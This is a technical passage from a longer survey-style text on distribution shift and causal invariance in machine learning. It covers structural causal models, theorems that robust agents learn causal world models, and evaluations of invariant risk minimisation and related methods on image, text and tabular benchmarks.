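A model can stay confident when distribution shift lowers its accuracy. Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They trained it on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of familiar lengths, copies with lower perplexity were nearly always more accurate (the correlation was −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so copies with lower perplexity tended to be less accurate. The most accurate copy on these long strings had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident.

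They chose this task because it has a simple rule that is hard for transformers to extend to longer inputs. The experiment therefore shows that the ranking can reverse, but not how often it does with large models and ordinary text.

Averaging over a long text can also hide an important error. Suppose a model has to copy 1,000 bits. It gives the correct bit a probability of 0.999 in 999 positions, but only 0.01 in the remaining one. The average loss is about 0.006, which is close to zero, yet the copy is wrong. Veličković and colleagues studied a broad class of transformers that always choose the most probable bit. They proved that if such a model can copy any length of an endless sequence with near certainty, then for every sufficiently long stretch there is another string, different in a single bit, that the model copies wrongly with a loss close to zero.

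The measurements of drift in web text described earlier also used average log loss. They are good evidence that older models predict newer text less well, but we can't infer from them how many more questions those models would get wrong.

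## What makes a relation stable when the data change

The altitude of a weather station affects its temperature, but changing the temperature doesn't change the altitude. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) uses this example to explain why some relations stay stable under a distribution shift and others don't. Austrian and Swiss stations have different distributions of altitude, and therefore of temperature, but air cools with height in much the same way in both countries. A model that learns to predict temperature from altitude in Austria should therefore work fairly well in Switzerland, whereas one that predicts altitude from temperature probably won't.

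### Two ways to split the same data

Let A be altitude and T the average temperature. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

P(A,T) = P(A) · P(T|A) = P(T) · P(A|T).

Both are correct within one country. To see what happens between countries, suppose that

T = 15 − 6.5 · A + noise,

with A in kilometres and noise that has a standard deviation of 1°C. These numbers are invented. In a mountainous country the altitudes have a standard deviation of 0.5 km, and in a flat one 0.1 km. The best slope for predicting temperature from altitude is −6.5°C per kilometre in both. The best slope for predicting altitude from temperature is

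−6.5 · v / (6.5² · v + 1), where v is the variance of altitude.

The slope of altitude (A) on temperature (T) is −0.141 kilometres per degree in the mountainous country and −0.046 in the flat one. A station that is one degree colder than average is likely to be 141 metres higher than average in the mountainous country but only 46 metres higher in the flat one, where most temperature differences come from other things, such as shade. P(A|T) depends on both the physics of the air and the heights at which people built stations, so a change in either alters it, whereas P(T|A) depends only on the physics.

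Even P(T|A) isn't always stable. At the same altitude, Kenya is warmer than Austria, so a relation that holds in both countries needs latitude as a second input. Global warming also changes the relation within Austria.

### Mechanisms and interventions

A structural causal model extends this to any number of variables. It has one assignment for each variable:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(direct causes of Xᵢ, Uᵢ),

where Uᵢ is noise and the noise terms are independent of each other. The joint distribution is then a product of mechanisms:

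P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) · … · P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ).

An intervention replaces one or more of the assignments and leaves the rest unchanged. A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant, and a soft one changes the function or the noise.

Suppose altitude (A) affects the temperature in greenhouses (T), and temperature affects how fast the tomatoes grow (G), with no other link between altitude and growth. The joint distribution is then the product of the mechanisms, P(A) · P(T|A) · P(G|T). If all the growers start heating their greenhouses to 20°C, only P(T|A) changes. P(A) stays the same because the greenhouses don't move, and P(G|T) stays the same because tomatoes at 20°C grow as they did before at that temperature.

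The same distribution can also be factored as P(G) · P(T|G) · P(A|T), and the heating changes all three factors. Growth rates shift, the temperature is 20°C whatever the growth rate, and temperature no longer helps predict altitude.

Data from a single environment often can't show which way of splitting the joint distribution follows the causal mechanisms. Schölkopf and colleagues mention the correlation between storks and human birth rates in Europe. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both. Without further assumptions, all three explanations can produce the same joint distribution, but only the first implies that releasing more storks would raise the birth rate.

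### Why a shift might leave most mechanisms alone

The greenhouse example assumes that heating doesn't also change how tomatoes respond to warmth. Schölkopf and colleagues state this as a general principle of *independent causal mechanisms*, under which changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. For example, a list of station altitudes gives no information about how fast air cools with height.

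The principle usually fails in the reverse direction, from effect to cause. *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2011) concludes that unlabelled inputs can help a model predict causes from effects, but shouldn't help it predict effects from causes. Handwritten digits are effects, because a writer intends a 7 before producing the image. Images of 7s tend to resemble each other, so unlabelled images can help a classifier find the boundaries between digits. Altitude is a cause of temperature, so extra altitude readings without temperatures teach a model nothing about how temperature changes with altitude.

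From the same principle, the 2021 paper derives the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. A model built from mechanisms could then adapt by relearning those few. Suppose a cause and its effect each have ten possible values. The distribution of the cause has 9 free numbers, and the distribution of the effect given the cause has 90. If only the cause's distribution shifts, a model that follows the causal direction has to relearn 9 numbers, while a model that follows the reverse direction generally has to relearn all 99. If only the distribution of the effect given the cause shifts, the counts are 90 and 99, so the advantage nearly disappears. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) supports part of this. It finds that causal models adapt much faster when the intervention is on the cause.

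Neither idea always holds. The word "usually" in the hypothesis allows exceptions, and a war or a pandemic can change many mechanisms at once. Both ideas also assume that we have the right variables. Photographs come as pixels, which are not the causes and effects of interest, and Schölkopf and colleagues consider finding better variables a central unsolved problem.

Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces the idea to the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, who recognised in 1943 that the relation between a quantity and its causes stays the same when other things change. Economists came to call such relations autonomous. Herbert Simon later used invariance as a test of causal order, taking the true order to be the one that stays the same under the right kind of intervention.

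### Why direct causes are safest in the worst case

If mechanisms do stay put, predicting from direct causes has a guarantee that no other method of prediction has. Let C stand for the direct causes of the target Y, and suppose that

Y = m(C) + ε,

where ε is noise with mean 0 and variance σ². Bühlmann looks for the predictor whose largest average squared error, over all environments, is as small as possible. The answer is m(C), under these assumptions:

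- The inputs X include all of C, and ε is independent of C. A hidden confounder would break this.
- The function m and the distribution of ε are the same in every environment, and nothing else acts on Y directly.
- The environments include every intervention that sets the inputs to fixed values, however extreme.
- Only the worst environment matters.

Bühlmann states the result for linear models, but a short argument covers other models too. The prediction m(C) leaves only ε unexplained, so its error is σ² in every environment. Any other predictor f must differ from m for at least one setting x of the inputs. Some environment sets the inputs to exactly x. The inputs then give no information about ε, so the average squared error there is

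σ² + (m(c) − f(x))²,

where c is the part of x that contains the direct causes. This is larger than σ², so f has a worse worst case. If f and m are linear with different weights, the gap grows without limit as the inputs become more extreme.

The result depends mostly on the assumption about extreme interventions, as in the river example. It also assumes that m is known. If no station in the training data stands above 2 km, the data alone don't determine the relation at 3 km, and a model that uses only altitude can still be wrong there.

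### What an agent must know to adapt

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent that does well under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

In this setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy. A shift can set any variable to a fixed value or transform its values, for example by adding a constant. It can also be a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which shift has happened but can't train under the new conditions. Adapting without being told the shift is at least as hard, so it also requires any knowledge the agent needs when it is told.

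Two further assumptions are that the decision does not affect the environment variables that influence utility, and that no single policy is best under every distribution. Without the second assumption, an agent could succeed while knowing nothing about its environment.

The proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a doctor must give antibiotics either to everyone on a ward or to no one. Treating an infected patient gains 3 units of utility, and treating an uninfected patient loses 1. We want to learn p, the probability of infection when every patient has a catheter, from the doctor's decisions alone.

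1. Put catheters in all the patients. If p is 0.4, treatment gains 3 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 units per patient on average, so a good doctor treats.
2. Remove all infections instead. Treatment now loses 1 unit per patient, so the doctor doesn't treat.
3. Mix the two conditions, so that a share q of the patients come from the catheter condition and the rest have no infection. The average gain is q(4p − 1) − (1 − q) = 4pq − 1.
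4. Vary q and note where the decision switches. The gain is zero at q = 1/(4p), so a switch at q = 0.625 reveals that p = 0.4.
5. Repeat this with catheters removed from everyone. If the switch comes at q = 0.833, the probability of infection without a catheter is 0.3.

The two probabilities differ, so catheters cause infections. If catheters and infections were only correlated, forcing a change in catheters would not have moved the switch point. Richens and Everitt apply the same method to each variable in turn, working backwards from the utility. For an agent with no regret, this recovers the full causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect the utility. The exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of an outcome but never its average.

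An agent with some regret reveals a less precise model. If the doctor can lose up to 0.06 units per patient, the switch can come anywhere between q = 0.59 and q = 0.66, so p lies between 0.38 and 0.43. In general, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and the model can miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

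If full robustness requires a causal model, the training data and the learner's built-in assumptions must together be enough to identify one. More data from a single environment usually won't help, for the same reason that we can't tell from the stork statistics what storks do. Text may be an exception. After the release of GPT-3.5, Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal models, remarked that training text can itself contain causal information, which a program can cite without access to the underlying data.

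The theorem covers only agents that cope with interventions on every relevant variable, and no known agent meets that standard. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to reveal partial causal knowledge. An observer can work out the causal model from the agent's policy, but the agent may not consult such a model when it decides. The doctor's decision changes with q, so a robust agent uses relations that shift and adjusts them when they do, rather than ignoring them.

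*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) relaxes some of the conditions, extending the result to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot that moves tools around a factory.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that face new goals in an environment whose rules stay fixed. Their proof also uses a switch point. A robot has to choose between two goals, such as making a grip succeed at most k times in 100 attempts or more than k times. The value of k at which it changes its choice gives away the grip's success rate. Suppose an agent achieves every goal with up to n steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. One can then recover each probability p in the environment with an error of at most

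√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.105 with 51 steps and 0.033 with 501. Agents that pursue only immediate results need no such model, because they can be optimal whatever the probabilities are. Coping with distribution shifts takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. An agent can plan well if it can predict how two quantities change together, even if it doesn't know which affects the other.

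The bound assumes that the agent is competent at every goal in the set. In a simulation with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues still recovered accurate models on average from agents that failed some goals completely. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version that requires low regret only on average and allows agents to randomize their choices. The recovered model predicts the effects of actions but not counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who recovered on a drug would have recovered without it. Nayebi also proved that agents that see only part of their environment need a memory that distinguishes situations with clearly different prospects to achieve low regret.

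### Invariance as a sign of truth

In *Against All Likelihood* (November 2026), Lopez-Paz argues more broadly that invariance is a better guide to truth than probability. A language model's probability for a statement reflects how often similar statements appear in its training text. According to Lopez-Paz, a high probability is neither necessary for truth, since people win lotteries every day, nor sufficient, since a lie becomes probable if people repeat it often enough.

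Suppose one website states 9,000 times that the capital of France is Berlin, and 1,000 other sites each state once that it is Paris. In the pooled text, 90% of the statements name Berlin, although all but one of the sources name Paris. A model that minimises average loss on this text, without knowing the source, will answer Berlin. Removing duplicates, as developers of web corpora do, would help because it brings the count closer to one statement per source.

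The lottery example is less convincing. A model that gives each ticket a tiny chance of winning is correct, and given a newspaper report that names the winner, it can give that name a high probability. Rare events show that we shouldn't reject a statement merely because it was improbable beforehand, but not that training for likelihood goes wrong.

Lopez-Paz draws the positive half of the argument from philosophy and physics. In *Invariances* (2001), the philosopher Robert Nozick defined an objective fact as one that stays the same under all admissible transformations. In special relativity, for instance, the length of a rod depends on how fast the observer is moving, but the spacetime interval, which combines the distance and time between two events, is the same for every observer. The interval is therefore a better candidate for an objective fact. Nozick thought invariance explains why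 we can reach objective facts from different angles, why people can agree on them, and why they don't depend on what anyone believes.

The physicist Eugene Wigner wrote that physics would be impossible if every phenomenon depended on an unmanageable number of conditions. The path of a falling body, for example, depends on its initial position and velocity, but not on the lighting or the temperature of nearby objects. Wigner's point resembles the assumption that each variable has only a few direct causes.

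In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward held that a generalisation describes a causal relationship if and only if it is invariant under some appropriate set of interventions. This makes invariance a matter of degree. "Water boils at 100°C" holds in kitchens at sea level but not in the mountains, while a version that includes air pressure holds in both. Like Cho, Woodward concluded that a claim of invariance must name the changes it covers.

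These arguments support invariance better as a guide for finding mechanisms than as a test of individual statements. Agreement between sources is weak evidence if they all copied the same mistake. Lopez-Paz accepts that this applies to a single language model, whose answers in different contexts can share an error that runs through its training corpus. Strict invariance can also be too strong a requirement. In the example above, one of the 1,001 sites doesn't give the answer "Paris", so we must first decide that this site is unreliable, and we can't use invariance to decide that.

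Lopez-Paz argues that some of a model's use will always be out of distribution, because the world keeps producing new environments. The argument replies to what Lopez-Paz considers the main counterargument, that enough data make a separate principle of invariance unnecessary. Wigner conceded a similar point about physics when he wrote that invariance principles would lose their place if someone discovered the universal law of nature.

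### Which changes should a relation survive?

Nozick's definition depends on the word "admissible", and he accepted that nobody can list the admissible transformations in advance. Scientists revise the list as they learn more, and each revision changes which facts count as objective. The philosopher Federica Russo reached a similar conclusion about social science, where there is "no golden recipe" for dividing a population into environments.

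Calling a relation invariant is circular if we count only the changes it survives, because every relation would then qualify. Woodward's approach avoids this if we name the changes before testing the relation. The claim that machines should learn stable relations then becomes a set of narrower claims, such as that a diagnosis model should still work when the scanner changes.

Requiring a relation to hold across too many changes is also a mistake, because few useful relations would qualify. If every year counts as a separate environment, the question of who governs France has no stable answer. Lopez-Paz therefore advises against treating periods of time as environments when a model keeps learning from new data, since this would discard new facts along with the noise. Unconnected groups of users would be a better choice.

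Social regularities are the hardest test of stability, because people can change the mechanism that produces them. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) discusses a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital had been more likely to send these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. The developers wanted the model to help decide whom to admit, so a hospital that followed its predictions might have sent home the patients who most needed care.

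The link between asthma and survival was causal but unstable, because it depended on a hospital policy of admitting patients with asthma to intensive care. If the records had shown who went to intensive care, a model could have used this as an input, and its predictions would have held under any admission policy. They would still have become outdated if intensive care improved.

Subbaswamy and colleagues also tested a milder case, hourly bike rentals over two years, with each season as an environment. One model used temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. The other used only humidity and wind speed, which a search for stable inputs had selected. Each model learned from one season and predicted rentals in the other three. The errors below are mean squared errors for the square root of the number of rentals.

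| Inputs | Median error, same season | Average error, other seasons | Range of errors, other seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 37 | 51 | 105 |
| Humidity and wind speed | 41 | 58 | 35 |

The stable inputs gave more consistent results, but the full set of inputs was more accurate on average, even in seasons the model was not trained on. The comparison was slightly biased towards the stable inputs, because the search that selected them used data from all four seasons. People probably respond differently to the same temperature in spring and autumn, but temperature still helps to predict how many will rent a bike.

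## Methods that search for relations shared across environments

A search through the data found the stable inputs for the bike-rental model. Several methods automate such a search by comparing labelled environments, and some also learn the candidate features.

### Testing every set of inputs

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed a way to find the direct causes of a target among a list of measured inputs. It relies on the stability of the relation between a target and its direct causes. A simple version has four steps:

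1. Pick a set of inputs and fit a regression that predicts the target from them, using the data from all environments together.
2. Compare the residuals (the gaps between actual and predicted values) across environments, and reject the set if their mean or variance differs significantly.
3. Do the same for every other set of inputs, including the empty one.
4. Return the inputs that appear in every set that passed.

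In the earlier river example, rainfall affects the river's level, and the level affects a gauge's reading. Suppose the noise in the level and the noise in the gauge each have a variance of 1 everywhere, while rainfall has a variance of 1 in region A and 4 in region B.

| Inputs | Residual variance in A | Residual variance in B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | Rejected |
| Gauge | 0.70 | 0.85 | Rejected |
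| Rainfall | 1 | 1 | Passes |
| Rainfall and gauge | 0.5 | 0.5 | Passes |

Rainfall is the only input in both sets that pass, so the method selects it. Rainfall and gauge together predict the level better, but that set passes only because the gauges work equally well in both regions.

If each test wrongly rejects a valid set at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% chance that every input in the answer is a direct cause. This is because the last step removes everything outside the true set of causes whenever that set passes its test. The other tests can't change this, so the method needs no correction for running many of them.

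The guarantee limits false discoveries, but the method can still miss causes. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set of inputs passes the test and the method returns no causes. It finds more causes with more environments and larger differences between them. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues proved that all the causes become identifiable if someone intervenes on each input separately in at least one environment.

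The basic method also assumes that no hidden variable affects both the target and its causes, and that the target's mechanism doesn't change between environments. The original river example breaks the second assumption, because the noise in the river's level differed between environments. With enough data, the tests would reject every set, including the correct one.

The search takes a lot of computation because p inputs have 2^p possible sets, which means 1,024 sets for 10 inputs and more than a billion for 30. Assuming at most three causes among 100 inputs still leaves about 167,000 sets to test. Researchers can also discard most inputs beforehand with a standard regression method, but this lowers the guarantee from 95% to 90%. Neither shortcut helps much with photographs, where the useful inputs are features such as an animal's shape rather than single pixels.

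### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* proposes learning the features as well. In this method, known as IRM, a network Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Training has to solve a problem with two levels:

choose Φ and w to minimise the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over all training environments e,

subject to: in every environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w.

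If the features include the background of a photograph, the best classifier gives it more weight in environments where it is more reliable. No single w is then best everywhere, so the constraint rules out those features. Checking the constraint requires a separate minimisation for every environment, which is too slow inside the training of a neural network. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the prediction itself, fixes w at the number 1, and minimises

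the sum over e of R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)².

The slope is zero when making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller wouldn't reduce the risk in that environment. The weight of this penalty is λ, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

In the original river example, let e² be 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. The best multiplier for the gauge reading is 0.67 in the first environment and 0.89 in the second. Predicting the level as 0.8 times the gauge reading therefore gives slopes of 0.64 and −1.28, and the penalty is 0.41 + 1.64 = 2.05 before multiplying by λ. For rainfall, the best multiplier is 1 in both environments, so using it gives a penalty of zero. Among all weighted sums of rainfall and gauge, only rainfall alone and a constant prediction of zero have no penalty in either environment. The constant has a higher error, so with a large λ the method predicts the level from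 rainfall alone.

The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, in which a model has to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random, so even a model that identified every digit correctly would be right only 75% of the time. They coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the test images.

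| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

Colour alone gives 85% accuracy on the training data, so ERM relied on it and failed when the relation reversed. IRM came close to the accuracy of the model without colour input, but scored almost 17 points lower than ERM on the training environments. The task suits IRM well because its one spurious feature varies in strength across environments, while the digit is equally reliable in all of them.

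### Other ways to compare environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) discusses alternatives such as REx, which penalises the variance of the risks across environments. On Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses colour has error rates of 20% and 10% in the two training environments, while one that uses the digit has 25% in both. A strong enough penalty therefore favours the digit. But a stable relation can have different risks in different environments. In the river example, the prediction from rainfall has an error of 1 in one environment and 4 in the other because the river is less predictable in the second, and REx would penalise it.

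Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the error of the worst group. If the groups are the two training environments of Colored MNIST, it selects a classifier that uses colour over one that uses the digit, because their worst error rates are 20% and 25% respectively. If the groups are instead the four combinations of label and colour, a classifier that uses colour is always wrong in two of them, so group DRO selects the one that uses the digit. To form these four groups, the developer must already know which feature is spurious and record it for every example.

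Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary*, change the training step instead. For each weight, they compute the direction in which each environment would move it, and they skip the update if too many environments disagree. They compare this to learning from two used books of chess puzzles, one with arrows marking the solutions and the other with handwritten answers. A reader could solve each book from its own markings, but only learning to play chess helps with both. If ten environments each moved a weight in a random direction, all ten would agree only 0.2% of the time, so patterns peculiar to one environment have little effect. In a task based on CoinRun, a model trained with this method to imitate a player did better on new levels.

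### Too few environments

Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that IRM can fail even with unlimited data from each environment. Suppose that a developer wants to tell cows from camels and has scores for the greenness of the ground and the cloudiness of the sky. These are the average scores for cows, and camels have the same averages with a minus sign:

| Training environment | Greenness | Cloudiness | Sum |
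|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Country B | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each score has independent noise with a variance of 1. Greenness and cloudiness each change their relation to the animal between the two countries, but their sum has the same relation in both, so IRM does not rule it out. A score for the animal's shape that averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels, with the same noise, identifies 84% of animals correctly, compared with 98% for the sum. IRM would therefore use the sum, even though it would fail in a country with green deserts. Adding a third country where both averages are 1 solves the problem, because no combination of greenness and cloudiness is stable across all three.

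For linear models of this kind, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that IRM finds the best stable predictor if there are more environments than unstable features, and otherwise relies on them. Colored MNIST has two training environments and one unstable feature. Ordinary photographs probably have far more unstable features than there are environments to train on.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for non-linear models is more pessimistic. They proved that a predictor can behave almost exactly like the best stable one on the training data and score nearly optimally under the IRM penalty, but behave like ERM in environments that are different enough. If the unstable correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. This is possible because the penalty depends only on predictions for inputs that occur in training, and a flexible model can follow another rule elsewhere. The proof does not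 show that training would find such a predictor. They extended all these results to REx and similar methods.

### When the penalty misses a change

Lopez-Paz, a co-author of the IRM paper, counts *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) among the works that found limited support for IRM over ERM. One weakness of IRM is that its practical penalty only tests whether scaling the predictions would help, which is a much weaker requirement than the principle behind the method.

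In a small example of this gap, a cow counts as +1, a camel counts as −1, and the loss is squared error. The shape in the picture indicates the right animal 90% of the time in every environment. The background indicates the right animal 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. One rule uses only the shape and predicts +0.8 for a cow shape and −0.8 for a camel shape. Another rule also takes its sign from the shape, but the size of its prediction is 0.956 when the background agrees with the shape and 0.294 when it doesn't.

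| Rule | Errors in training | Error in the test | Penalty in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.36 and 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Shape and background | 0.30 and 0.24 | 0.76 | 0 |

IRMv1 favors the rule that uses the background, however large λ is. Yet when shape and background both suggest a cow, the picture shows one 97% of the time in the first training environment, 99% in the second and 50% in the test. The rule still picks the right animal 90% of the time, because the shape determines the sign of its output, but its confidence is badly wrong. No such rule exists if the shape is right less than about 85% of the time. This may be one reason IRM did well on Colored MNIST, where the digit predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time.

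### DomainBed and later tests

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a test suite called DomainBed and used it to compare nine methods on seven datasets, each with several domains, such as photographs and sketches. Carefully implemented ERM matched the best results on all the datasets. This is strong evidence against the specialized methods, particularly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both worked on IRM.

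"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. A large penalty weight λ usually lowers accuracy in familiar environments, so a developer who validates there will tend to choose a small one. Choosing λ by accuracy in the test environment avoids this, but nobody would have that information before release.

The comparison looked much the same in October 2026. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, tested three of the DomainBed datasets with a fixed image network and trained only the layers on top. These are average accuracies on domains left out of training:

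| Dataset | ERM | IRM | REx | Behnam and Wang's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.0% | 64.3% |
| VLCS | 74.3% | 74.5% | 73.6% | 78.7% |
| OfficeHome | 56.5% | 56.1% | 55.9% | 59.6% |

Behnam and Wang's method tries to work out from the data which kind of relation is stable. For example, the probability of the label given the features may stay the same across environments, or the probability of the features given the label. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because they chose the penalty weight by accuracy on the test domains. When they trained the whole network in a smaller test with photographs left out, their method scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM.

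Behnam and Wang also ran a version of Colored MNIST with 5,000 images per training environment. IRM scored 21.3%, ERM 27.2% and the new method 45.2%, all worse than guessing. They argue that IRM looks for the wrong kind of stability in this task. IRM's earlier score of 66.9% makes that doubtful, and the smaller training sets or different settings seem more likely causes of its low score here.

### IRM on text

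A study from November 2026 is much more favourable to IRM. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, used book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, and created a spurious correlation in each in three ways:

- They inserted words that depended on the label.
- They inserted words that depended on a hidden confounder, which also affected the label.
- They kept mostly those examples in which an existing feature matched the label (selection bias).

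The correlation was stronger in one training environment than in the other, and reversed in the test. Here are the results for predicting whether readers found a book review helpful:

| Source of the correlation | ERM, familiar data | IRM, familiar data | ERM, after reversal | IRM, after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Hidden confounder | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
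| Selection | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |

Across all nine combinations of dataset and method, IRM was 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate than ERM after the reversal, but 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on familiar data. IRM often started to discard the spurious words even when the two training environments differed only slightly, and larger differences helped more. When the environments did not differ, IRM did no better than ERM.

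Grunenwald and colleagues also tested correlations that already exist in text. They trained models on biographies to tell two professions apart, such as physician and nurse. They selected the training data so that the person's gender matched the stereotype for the profession 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the relation in the test data. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRM. On the hardest pair, attorney and paralegal, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, still slightly below chance.

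The gain was much smaller when they inserted actors' names into 5% of film reviews, with Morgan Freeman usually in positive ones and Adam Sandler in negative ones. A moderate penalty raised accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. A penalty ten times larger made the model much less sensitive to the names but reduced accuracy to 70.4%.

These results are compatible with DomainBed's, because Grunenwald and colleagues built their environments so that the spurious correlation varied while the useful relation stayed the same, as IRM requires. DomainBed's environments, such as photographs and sketches, may not differ in a way that reveals any particular spurious correlation. Earlier research cited by Grunenwald and colleagues found the same pattern when models judged whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, and more when researchers built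 them around a known bias. The new study kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear layer on top. Its results may not apply when the whole model is trained, because the model then has more ways to satisfy the penalty without becoming robust.

### When nobody has labelled the environments

When data has no environment labels, developers can split it by a recorded variable, such as the website or the year. According to Peters and colleagues, their guarantee still holds as long as the target doesn't affect the variable used for the split. Splitting the data at random is useless, because both halves then have the same distribution.

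Other methods try to infer useful groups. XRM, by Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), discovers environments automatically. JTT trains a model with ERM, then trains again with more weight on the examples that the first model got wrong.

In Colored MNIST, a model that uses only colour is wrong about exactly those images whose colour doesn't match the label. Separating its correct answers from its mistakes gives one group where colour always matches the label and one where it never does, while the digit is right 75% of the time in both. IRM could then discard colour. But if the first model used only the digit, its mistakes would be the images with flipped labels. Colour would then look stable and the digit unstable, so IRM would discard the digit. The approach therefore depends on the first model learning the spurious feature, which is plausible when that feature is easier to learn.

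### A procedure for language models

Lopez-Paz suggests in *Against All Likelihood* that language models could search for invariance when they answer a question, with different contexts as the environments:

1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer to the question.
2. Have it answer the question separately in each of these contexts, with its reasoning if available.
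3. Ask it what stays the same across the answers, and return only that.
4. If the answers have nothing in common, abstain.

A common alternative is majority voting, in which the model answers the same prompt many times and the most frequent answer is chosen. Suppose a patient has joint pain and is always tired. If the model names lupus in six of ten answers, the vote returns lupus. In Lopez-Paz's procedure, the model would answer as a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. It might suggest lupus, anaemia and a thyroid disorder, but recommend a blood test each time. The final answer would be to take a blood test, without naming a disease. This is safer but less informative, and Lopez-Paz warns that too many contexts can leave an answer with no content.

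Lopez-Paz thinks this could work better than IRM because a written answer reveals more than a label. A classifier outputs only "waterbird", whereas a language model may write that it chose this answer because of the water in the background. That helps only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

The procedure is a sketch, and Lopez-Paz reports no experiments with it. Its most serious weakness is that one model's answers can all share an error from its training text. Lopez-Paz recommends using other models, retrieved documents or real experiments to find such errors. The model also has to identify what its own answers have in common, and it could get this wrong.

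An optional last step is to train the model on the question and the final answer. Lopez-Paz suggests that invariance could more generally help a continually learning model decide which new data are worth learning from. If groups of users were the environments, the model would learn an election result mentioned in every group but would be little affected by a rumour that appears in only one.

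## When using only stable relations predicts worse

A method that searches for stable relations may do badly because the search failed, rather than because the relations predict badly. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this more directly in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They skipped the search and gave ordinary models only the inputs known to be causes of the target. Across 16 prediction tasks, models that used all the inputs were more accurate in both familiar and new environments.

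### Sixteen tasks with hand-picked causes

The data are tables of survey answers, medical records and similar information. Fourteen of the tasks come from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). In each task, a model learns from some environments and then faces a new one, such as another region. Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner to sort the inputs into overlapping groups:

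- *Causal* inputs almost certainly affect the target, and the target is unlikely to affect them.
- *Arguably causal* inputs include all of these, plus inputs that may affect the target or that influence it and are influenced by it.
- *Anti-causal* inputs are almost certainly effects of the target.

The causal inputs for a diabetes diagnosis are education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal.

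| Task | New environment | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | The US South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| High blood pressure | Overweight or obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | Patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

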